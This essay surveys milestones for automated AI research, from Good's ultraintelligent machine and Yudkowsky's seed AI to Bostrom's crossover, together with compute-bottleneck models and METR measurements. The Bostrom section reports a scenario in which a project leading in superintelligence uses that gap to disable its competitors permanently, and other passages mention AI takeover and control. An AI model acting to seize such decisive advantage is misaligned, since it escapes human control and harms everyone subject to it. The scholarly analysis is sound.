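# Milestones of automated AI research, from seed AI to the superhuman coder

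## What a milestone of automated AI research has to specify

Forecasters use "AI research" broadly, to mean all the work of making AI systems more capable: engineering, experiments and choosing which directions to pursue. Until a few years ago, people did practically all of this work, but the idea that machines might take it over is much older. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Alan Turing in 1951 and the statistician I. J. Good in the mid-1960s for the idea that AI systems would one day design better successors. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to a system makes it better at producing the next one. If this process squeezes years of progress into months or less, it is an intelligence explosion.

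AI can contribute to AI research to varying degrees, from a tool that saves a programmer an hour to a machine that designs its successor unaided. People who try to identify the point at which AI begins to drive its own development usually name a milestone. They describe an AI system or a state of affairs and propose that its arrival marks that point.

Whether AI research counts as automated can depend on how the milestone is described, as a 2026 study of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying research at the company and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times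 as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found human researchers still in control. AI could therefore be said to have begun driving its own development at Anthropic if the milestone concerns the source of the extra speed, but not if it requires research to continue without people. Even if AI supplied all of the extra speed, the old rate would still make up slightly more than half of the new one. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

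### Choosing experiments and carrying them out

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, divides the software side of AI research into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection means thinking up ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply, while implementation means writing the code, running the experiment and monitoring it. Forecasters call skill at selection "research taste".

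In one sketch of a typical month at a leading laboratory, a big training run takes most of the computing power and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that survive go on to larger tests and eventually into a big run. The chips are rarely idle, because while one team writes code or puzzles over a result, they run another team's experiment.

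Kokotajlo and Lifland expect machines to master implementation first, because code exists in enormous quantity and a test can show whether it works, whereas nobody has a quick test for whether an experiment was worth running. Later evidence mostly supports them, though success varies widely between implementation tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, with internal figures up to October 2026, reports that the success rate of agents working on their own was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a task that requires judgment, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. However, Chan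 and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted better than experts, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed. The order Kokotajlo and Lifland predict is therefore reasonable but uncertain.

### Labour, computing power and the two kinds of progress

Researchers also need computing power ("compute") for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, separate four inputs: human labour, compute for research experiments, compute for training the main models, and compute for running trained models. A laboratory that automates its research turns the last of these into labour, but it still needs compute for the experiments that its AI workers design.

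Whether plentiful labour can make up for scarce experiments is one of the main disputes in the field. Whitfill and Wu write the growth of algorithm quality, A, as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where K is experiment compute, L is labour, F combines the two into research effort and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ captures whether proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve (above 1) or harder (below 1), and λ, at most 1, captures the loss when many workers tackle problems in parallel. Once AI can replace a researcher, better algorithms let the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows with A and the loop closes.

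Whether growth becomes explosive depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, careful thought can substitute for experiments, and growth is explosive when φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments limits the research effort however many workers there are, so explosive growth requires φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant human staff could then have caused explosive growth without any AI.

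They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible answers. When they measured raw compute, the estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour substitutes for compute very well. When they instead measured how many experiments the compute could run at close to the size of the largest current models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make extra labour useless without extra experiments. The data are thin, and they assumed for every firm and year that experiments used a third as much compute as training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. A year later, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on compute as mixed.

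Kokotajlo and Lifland take a middle position. Based on informal polls, they guess that a frontier researcher with a tenth of the compute would progress at 40% of the usual pace, and one with a thirtieth at about 22%. If everyone in a laboratory suddenly worked 30 times faster, each would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour's worth of work. Progress would then be about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22 = 6.6).

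These milestones concern software progress, which means better algorithms, data, code and working methods that get more capability out of the chips a laboratory already has. Hardware progress means more and better chips. Both raise effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, but they feed back into research at very different speeds. A laboratory can use an improved model for research almost at once, while a better chip design has to wait for factories and data centres, typically for years. That is why so much of the recent argument concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better algorithms alone.

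### Why fast coding does not mean fast research

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain from speeding up one part of a job:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If a research project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding 30 times faster, then coding takes a sixth of a week and the other work still takes five weeks. The project now takes 5.17 weeks, which is 1.94 times faster. Even infinitely fast coding would leave five weeks of other work, so the project could never go more than twice as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the original work.

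Forecasters use the limiting form, 1/(1 − f), when they assume AI does its share of the tasks, f, in negligible time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* guesses that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which gives a speed-up between 1.33 and 2. This speed-up applies only to labour. In the same model, research output depends on both labour and compute, and the exponent on labour is small. If it is 0.25, which is within METR's range, doubling effective labour raises research output by only 19%.

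Amdahl's law caps the speedup only if the laboratory keeps working in the same way, and it might not. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that making coding about 100 times faster would make software progress as a whole 5 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, that would require coding to fill about 81% of researchers' time. Their estimate rests instead on changes in how the laboratory works. With coding nearly instant, it could put all its experiment compute into its best project, run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they waste a run. The 5 is a guess, as they say, but the reasoning behind it is sound.

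### Time horizon

Nobody observes f directly, so forecasters most often use METR's time horizon instead, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports 228 tasks in the January 2026 version of the task set, typically with about four human attempts at each. METR then fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human time and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI can work unattended. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes,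 with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

That interval is wide because too few tasks were still hard enough for the models, and the problem got worse. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but in the rest of the title they still say that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

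The tasks are also less messy than real research. METR scores each one on sixteen signs of messiness, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average of 3.2 for the earlier suite, with no task above 8. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's own estimate of a 46% success rate in October on research tasks of two to four hours supports his claim about how long these horizons are, leaving aside how fast they are growing.

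A time horizon doesn't convert into a speed-up either. METR notes that estimating a speed-up would require knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest of the work themselves. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies to track this kind of information directly, including how researchers divide their time.

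### Four questions to ask of any milestone

Two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether it has passed a milestone, unless whoever proposed the milestone answered these:

- Which work does the AI do?
- Which humans serve as the comparison?
- How fast does the AI work, in how many copies, and at what cost?
- What do its proponents expect to follow?

Whether Anthropic had reached a milestone in the summer of 2026 would depend on whether the milestone measured code or research. Chan and colleagues cite the company's own figures, which show that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026 and completed 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level human supervision.

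"Human-level" is also vague unless the milestone specifies which humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. The sample was small and made up of acquaintances, but even half that gap would be a large difference between an AI that matches the median researcher and one that matches the best. METR's task times come from a different group, professionals with about five years' experience on average who were new to the project they worked on. METR says that top engineers at the AI companies would be faster.

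Speed, number and cost matter because an AI that equals a great researcher, works at the same pace and costs more to run would change little. People usually expect AI researchers to be faster and cheaper than human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 of them. That gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once they allow for error. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as present systems do. It also counts only workers and leaves out the experiments they would have to wait to run. Some milestones specify such quantities, as AI 2027 does for its superhuman coder, but others do not.

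A milestone's definition is easily confused with its expected consequences, but a model can reach the milestone without those consequences following. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, yet thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

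The same caution applies to predictions of an explosion. Chan and colleagues summarize the feedback loop with a number r, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. But the 90% interval for one of those fields runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The calculation also starts from full automation, so it can't simply be carried over to a milestone at which people still choose the experiments.

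The main proposals, in rough order of date, are these:

- Around 2000: seed AI (Eliezer Yudkowsky)
- 2014: the crossover point (Nick Bostrom)
- 2016: transformative AI (Holden Karnofsky)
- 2023: automation of all cognitive tasks (Tom Davidson)
- 2024: the drop-in remote worker and the automated AI researcher (Leopold Aschenbrenner)
- April 2025: the superhuman coder (AI 2027)
- April 2025: the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher (AI 2027)
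- December 2025: the automated coder (AI Futures Project)
- 2023 to 2026: the thresholds and targets of the AI companies themselves

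## Seed AI, a program that rewrites its own source code

Seed AI has a forerunner in an argument by I. J. Good, who was chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
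2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Step 3 is plausible if people designed the first such machine. The machine designs better than they do, so it should be able to improve on their best design, which is itself. But Good compares the machine with one person at a time, and teams build machines. A computer that designs better than any single engineer might still do worse than a thousand specialists working for ten years.

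Step 4 holds only if the gains don't shrink too fast. If the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, even endless redesigns make it only about 21% better in total. Step 5 originally included a condition that some quotations omit. In the version on the e-book site Bookmate, which keeps the condition, the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

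Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both, so people would have to do the hardest part themselves. A few years earlier, he had described an approach closer to seed AI, in which people would educate a machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

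### A program that starts below human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, thought self-improvement would start well below human ability. He was replying to the philosopher Max More, who expected human-level AI at some point but doubted that it would lead at once to drastically superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky began listing the properties of a self-improving program that affected the answer, then decided they needed a page of their own. In September 1998 he announced the half-finished page, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. One of the page's alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs".

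The short definition comes from the same list a year later. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, claimed the term as his own invention and defined a seed AI as an AI that understands its own source code and is capable of rewriting it. Another member at once asked what "understand" meant for a program. Yudkowsky referred him to four abilities, which he also explains in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). Applied to source code, they are:

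- Representing: the AI has data structures that mirror the parts of a program.
- Noticing: it detects simple facts about those parts, such as similarities and causal links.
- Understanding: it connects those facts to goals, so that it knows what a piece of code is for.
- Inventing: it starts from a goal and creates a design that achieves it.

This rules out ordinary compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. A compiler can rewrite code to run faster, even its own, without understanding what the code is for.

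Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined seed AI differently, as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Because this definition is based on the program's purpose rather than its ability, as in the 1999 version, a program could count as seed AI years before it improved itself noticeably. The 2002 definition is therefore a poor marker of when rapid progress begins. Yudkowsky expected such a program to start as a crude but complete mind and use its limited intelligence to help build the rest of itself.

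Yudkowsky also explained why he thought this process would differ from all earlier progress. He divided any improvement process into an improver and the material it works on. In human culture, the material grows, and each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed essentially constant. He called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, changes to the material also make the improver more intelligent. A seed AI would improve itself in the strong sense because it would be both the improver and the material.

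### Yudkowsky's own milestones

*The Plan to Singularity* works backwards from seed AI to projects that a programmer could have started in 2000. By "Singularity" Yudkowsky meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The early stages were a new programming language, Flare, and an AI framework, Aicore, which volunteers would develop as open-source software. An industry would grow up around them and supply improvements. The later stages were these:

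- Self-optimizing compiler: the AI reads and writes machine code as easily as source code, and can therefore optimize its own program.
- Adaptive hardware: software that understands code makes chips with thousands of processors useful. The plan could do without this stage.
- Aicore Three: modules of the AI learn to connect themselves, and the AI improves parts of its own code. Yudkowsky expected superb optimization at this point but no new kind of design.
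- Ubiquitous AI: most programming consists of telling an AI in ordinary language what the program should do. The plan could do without this stage too.
- Elisson: researchers build the seed AI itself and explain every part of it to the AI, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the design.
- Transcendence: Elisson shows signs that it can go all the way. The project runs it on adequate hardware, if necessary a supercomputer that it rents for a few days and a couple of million dollars.

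Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. These were deadlines more than forecasts, because he wanted seed AI to arrive before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. He allowed four years to start an "AI gold rush" and six for the remaining work, and called all his development times wild guesses. After he helped found the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, in July 2000, he added a note calling much of his written plan obsolete. He now thought a private research team might build seed AI in three stages, with fewer resources than he had expected.

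He also got the order of the stages wrong. He was sure ubiquitous AI could not come before the self-optimizing compiler, because the programs would run too slowly. People now get programs by describing them to an AI, yet nobody had to build his compiler first.

In August 2001 Yudkowsky posted a more detailed sequence of milestones to another mailing list, SL4. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) builds on his longer design document, "General Intelligence and Seed AI", and gives no dates. The first milestone is that the parts of the AI work in isolation. The second is that they work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, which the programmers have planned in advance but general machinery carries out. After that the AI has to form its own concepts, combine them into thoughts and string thoughts together into deliberation.

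In one test, the programmers write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then delete it, put the AI in a simulated world where the concept would be useful, and see whether the AI forms it unaided. Yudkowsky expected the general concept of number to be extremely difficult, and guessed that people could teach the AI tic-tac-toe somewhat earlier.

All of this belonged to the first of three broad stages:

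- Stage I: the AI reaches general intelligence, while its self-modification remains unintelligent.
- Stage II: it uses its general intelligence to understand and redesign itself, and rewrites itself in machine code.
- Stage III: its skills, especially in design, rise to human level, or it gets more computing power, until it reaches the Singularity.

The post also defines a "hard takeoff" as the point when an AI has begun to improve itself without significant further human input and won't stop until it is well beyond human intelligence. Yudkowsky stressed that this differs from the moment when an AI starts to modify its own code. He guessed that a hard takeoff would begin after the AI thought in a humanlike way but well before it equalled people. He also wanted the safety work done much earlier, since a takeoff was conceivable during the first two stages.

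These milestones are precise only for someone building Yudkowsky's design. A language model can count billiard balls and play tic-tac-toe without a programmer having written a symbol for "three", and nobody could say which of his milestones it had passed.

*Levels of Organization* has a scale that works for any design, because it compares the AI's contribution with that of its programmers:

1. The AI helps no more than an ordinary compiler does.
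2. It improves a few of its components, without significantly speeding up the project.
3. It does a significant part of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity.
4. It makes roughly the same kind of improvements as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time.

Yudkowsky deliberately stopped there because AI researchers considered anything further taboo, but he then described the obvious next stage, in which the AI's contribution equals the programmers' and later exceeds it.

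### Sharp jumps and bottlenecks

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) describes the path of a seed AI in terms of its intelligence, its computing power, and its efficiency, which is how much intelligence it gets from that power. A more intelligent program can optimize its own code better, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again. In the short run the hardware is fixed, so the AI's path depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before.

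If each gain in intelligence leads to another 0.9 times as large, the gains add up to ten times the first, and progress stops. If the ratio is 0.99, they add up to a hundred times the first, and if it is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky called the point where the process begins to sustain itself the Transcend Point, and a point where the gains die out a bottleneck.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that the path of a seed AI would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He defended this view in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), posted to the Extropians list the day after he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He argued that improvement would be slow only when people intervened or added computing power, and that otherwise it would be either easy or very hard.

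Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to be program architecture. An AI that doesn't understand how its parts fit together can tune them, but it can't give itself new abilities. His evidence was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that applied its rules of thumb to the rules themselves. It had done well in areas from games to chip design, but it could not program itself to handle new domains. He guessed that once an AI got past this barrier, it would pass human intelligence without stopping. He admitted that too little computing power might hold it at the human level for some years, ten at most.

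Yudkowsky himself raised a good counterargument that More could have used. All people have about the same level of intelligence, so that level might be a limit for every kind of mind. He answered that people don't design their own brains. Genes and blind developmental processes wire them, so the human plateau is weak evidence about a mind that can redesign itself.

That answer is reasonable, but the all-or-nothing conclusion is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the ratio between successive gains stays on one side of 1. The ratio could hover around 1 for a long time if new improvements keep turning up as the easy ones run out. It also doesn't measure how long each round of improvement takes. A self-sustaining process looks sudden if each round takes an hour and gradual if each takes a year, and Yudkowsky conceded that people might see the jump happen slowly. The number r that Chan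 and colleagues used in 2026 plays much the same role as this ratio and remains just as uncertain.

### A tool that leaves its own code alone

Later in 1998 Billy Brown, another member of the list, asked why anyone should build something so dangerous. Brown suggested a powerful tool that would solve many kinds of problems and write better AIs, but would not be sentient. It would have one goal at a time and stop running when that goal was achieved. It would have no module for thinking about its own thought. It could write and modify other programs but could not recode itself while running. Brown expected the tool to improve more slowly than a seed AI but to arrive much sooner, perhaps soon enough for people to enhance their own intelligence before an AI took over the world.

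Yudkowsky replied that a useful AI needed the features Brown wanted to remove. Solving a problem in parts requires subgoals, so the AI could not be limited to a single goal. If two modules can analyse each other, the system is already examining itself. Without its ability to watch and adjust its own rules, Eurisko would "collapse in a heap". He also argued that somebody would eventually build a self-improving AI, whatever cautious people did.

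Brown was closer to the truth about usefulness, since AI models now write most of the code at a leading AI company without rewriting themselves as they run. Yudkowsky's point about the blurred boundary has held up better. He remarked that Brown's tool might end up redesigning pieces of itself, without knowing what they were, while a human implemented the changes. A model that works on its successor's training code is in much the same position.

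### Hanson's and Hall's objections

In the same 1998 exchange, the economist Robin Hanson used the history of growth to argue against sudden jumps. People have been improving themselves and their societies for a long time, he argued, and they make the easy, large improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later on. Whole economies improve together, rather than one creature improving by itself. Large, easy improvements are also very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. Hanson therefore questioned why an isolated seed AI would find a long run of large, easy improvements.

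Yudkowsky answered that history contains plenty of sudden breakthroughs, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, with slow refinement in between. He saw the same pattern in AI research, with a few big ideas among many failures. But his main reply was that the human past is the wrong comparison, because people were improved by a separate process, evolution, whereas a seed AI would improve itself.

Two days later Hanson argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most progress in AI, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, so experience with many little insights must matter. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that progress now depended on collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, and was doing so in a project called Cyc. In *Re: Singularity: Human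 AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the central insight of general relativity fits into two sentences but still takes years to understand. He also said that Lenat was wrong and that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

Hanson also pointed out that past breakthroughs had raised rates of growth, not levels. The number of Cro-Magnons didn't increase a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky's answer was mathematical. In ordinary growth something outside the system determines how fast it improves, but for a seed AI with intelligence y the rate depends on y itself:

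y′ = P(y)

This is correct, but it doesn't determine how fast intelligence grows. If P(y) = y², intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. If P(y) = y, it grows exponentially. If P(y) = √y, it grows only with the square of time, more slowly than many economies. Yudkowsky didn't rely on the equation, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow it. He based his forecast on his mental model of one particular design, and Hanson had no way to check that model.

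Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson still doubted that one project could outgrow a world of projects that share and trade improvements, and Yudkowsky still relied on the difference between an improver whose ability stays constant and one that improves itself. That difference is real and weakens Hanson's evidence, but it is not evidence for a jump. Yudkowsky had come close to admitting this in *Levels of Organization*, where he wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recast the dispute as a question about returns on investment in intelligence.

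J. Storrs Hall, another AI researcher, raised a different difficulty in a 2007 analysis of self-improving AI. Critics had long called the idea of a machine that learns and improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", and half a century of attempts to build one had failed. Yudkowsky had argued in 2002 that those programs lacked general intelligence, without which an AI remains little more than a compiler. He did not expect a seed AI to become intelligent from an unintelligent core. This accounts for the failures, but it also means researchers have to solve most of the problem of AI before self-improvement gives them any help.

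### What the idea took for granted

Yudkowsky's seed AI is a single program. He thought that projects might never choose to divide their hardware among several AIs, because one large mind would beat many small ones. In his comparison, six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. He hardly discusses the large population of AI workers that later forecasters imagine.

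He also assumed that people would write the program by hand and that its code would be legible. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter who places one pixel at a time. He thought an AI could have a sense for code, as people have a sense for shapes, and might therefore beat human programmers long before it matched them in general ability. This was a sensible guess for a program made of readable instructions, but present models consist mainly of numbers adjusted by training, which people can't read, understand and correct line by line.

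In 1999 Yudkowsky thought that a private effort would probably be too slow and that building a seed AI would take an industry, but by 2001 he had a small research team in mind. Both versions of the idea depend far more on insight than on experiments. The AI does invent and test new algorithms, but the tests use simple internal measures, such as how quickly it retrieves a concept, and the results don't take weeks.

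He did consider computing power. *Singularity Analysis* suggests that even a crude and almost unconscious seed AI might need a hundred times the power of the human brain, and that the amount of hardware might matter as much as all the complexities of design. *Levels of Organization* adds that a project with an impressive result might get the money for hundreds of times more hardware. But he meant this power for running the AI, and set none aside for experiments that would compete with it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, computing power for experiments is the scarce input.

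Training data is also missing from the idea of seed AI. In 2002 Yudkowsky doubted that any existing AI could work out for itself what two ways of storing the same list have in common. Current models explain this easily, but they learned from an enormous amount of text in which people had already explained it.

The 2002 scale only partly compares the AI with human researchers. It compares the AI with its own programmers, and includes the possibility that they might stay ahead because they outnumber it or because it is slow, but it doesn't specify how good those programmers are. Exceeding a team of six is a much lower bar than exceeding the staff of a large company, and exceeding everyone who works on AI is a higher bar still.

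### Training a successor

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and prepare the training of new models. This resembles strong self-improvement, since a better model can do better work on the next one. But the old model changes the code and data around the training process, and training then produces the numbers that make up the new model. The old model does not edit itself, and it need not understand how its own numbers or the new model's produce intelligent behaviour. This process is closer to Good's machine that designs better machines, or to Brown's tool, than to the 1999 definition of seed AI.

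The difference affects speed, because Yudkowsky's program could change a component and benefit at once. Improvements to the software that runs a model can also take effect quickly, but a new generation of models needs a large training run, with experiments before it and tests after it. Even if each generation led to a larger improvement than the last, the wait between generations would limit how sudden the change could be.

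Yudkowsky's 2002 scale still applies because it does not depend on how the AI works. Anthropic in 2026 was roughly at the third level, where AI does much of the work and people do most of the directing. METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration fits that level less well.

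## The crossover point, when a system does most of its own improving

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the crossover as the point after which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by others' work on it. This stage is just beyond the end of Yudkowsky's 2002 scale. The system can be a seed AI but doesn't have to be. Bostrom treats designing a successor as equivalent to self-improvement, so a language model that did most of the work on the next model would meet the definition.

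Bostrom expects the crossover to come during the takeoff, which he defines as starting when a machine matches a typical adult with modern tools and sources of information, and ending when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, largely because of what he expects to happen around the crossover.

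Bostrom gives an example in which a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, and one project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader has superintelligence at month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks the leader could use that gap to disable its competitors permanently.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

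Bostrom's argument rests on one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so if it doubles, the same effort yields half the gain. Bostrom concedes that the equation is qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities.

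Optimization power comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. The system reaches the crossover when it contributes more than the other two combined.

Bostrom expects optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, to rise throughout the takeoff. At first it rises because a machine that has reached human level attracts money, researchers and computing power. After the crossover, any gain in the system's ability produces a proportional gain in optimization power.

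He is less certain about recalcitrance, but he gives several reasons why it might be low around human level:

- Missing insight: if the lack of one key idea has held AI back, its discovery could take a system from below human level to far above it.
- Content: a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads enormously fast could master the Library of Congress within weeks.
- Hardware: a project whose system runs on a personal computer could scale it up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars.

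Bostrom adds that a project already relying on expensive supercomputers couldn't scale up so cheaply, so its takeoff might be slow. Today's AI companies are much closer to that situation than to a project running on a personal computer.

In Bostrom's fastest-growth example, outside effort alone doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capacity. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals the outside effort, so total effort has doubled. Capacity then doubles again in 7.5 months. It has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, and at month 18 it becomes infinite in the equation. He offers this only as an illustration and expects physical limits to intervene.

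The wait between generations of models sets a more mundane limit on growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth can't become infinite by a finite date unless the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a week, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

### What each improvement buys

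Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much further improvement each improvement leads to. He started with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The key number for a reactor is k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. At first, each time the team pulled the control rod out a little, the neutron level rose and then settled. Once k reached 1.0006, the neutron level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

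For AI, k corresponds to the ratio between successive gains in Yudkowsky's 1998 analysis. Progress would resemble economic growth if k were slightly above 1, and would be an intelligence explosion if k were far above 1. Both terms in Bostrom's equation affect k. An improvement adds to the system's optimization power, and recalcitrance determines how much further improvement that added power yields.

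A system can pass the crossover while k is still below 1. In an invented example, people improve a system by 10 points every round, and the system adds 0.6 points for each point gained in the previous round, so k is 0.6. The total gain per round climbs towards 25 points, of which the system contributes 15, or 60%, which puts it past the crossover. But progress never gets faster than 2.5 times what people achieve alone, and it dies out if they stop. In this setting, the crossover requires a k above 0.5, while a self-sustaining process requires a k of at least 1.

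The world economy could also grow faster and faster without any system in it reaching the crossover. Yudkowsky describes a view, which he attributes to Robin Hanson without claiming Hanson's approval, in which no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. The economy as a whole, including AI, could then still have a k above 1.

### A worked case

Bostrom writes that the crossover fundamentally changes the dynamic of growth. A simple case, made up for illustration and not taken from his book, shows that it need not. Let I be the system's intelligence, P a constant outside effort, aI the system's own effort and R a constant recalcitrance. Then

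dI/dt = (P + aI) / R

If the system starts from I = 0, the solution is

I = (P/a) · (e^(at/R) − 1)

The crossover comes when aI equals P, which happens at

t = R ln 2 / a

If a/R is 0.1 per year, the crossover comes after 6.9 years. This time does not depend on P, because extra outside effort improves the system faster but also raises the level the system has to match.

The speed of improvement rises by about 10.5% a year from the first day onwards, with no sudden change at the crossover. The system's share of the effort rises smoothly past 50% and reaches 75% after 13.9 years. Growth in Bostrom's 18-month example is far more explosive, but it also speeds up smoothly through the crossover if the system's own effort counts from the start.

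Now let the outside effort grow at a rate g, so that P = P₀e^(gt). If g is larger than a/R, the ratio of the system's effort to the outside effort approaches

(a/R) / (g − a/R)

This limit is above 1, and the crossover comes, only if a/R is more than half of g. If a/R is still 0.1 and g is 0.4, outside effort grows by about 49% a year and the system never does more than a quarter of the work. Yet after ten years it is about ten times as intelligent, on the equation's scale, as the system with constant outside effort, which passed the crossover three years earlier.

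The crossover depends on whether the system or its developers do most of the work of improving it, not on how fast it improves. A laboratory that dismissed most of its researchers might reach the crossover immediately, even as its progress slowed. The surge of investment that Bostrom expects at human level would speed up progress but postpone the crossover.

### Getting to the crossover

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, broke Bostrom's argument into ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) and said she didn't think it held. The step she found most controversial assumes that once people put great effort into a human-level AI, either this effort alone produces explosive growth before the crossover, or the crossover is already close.

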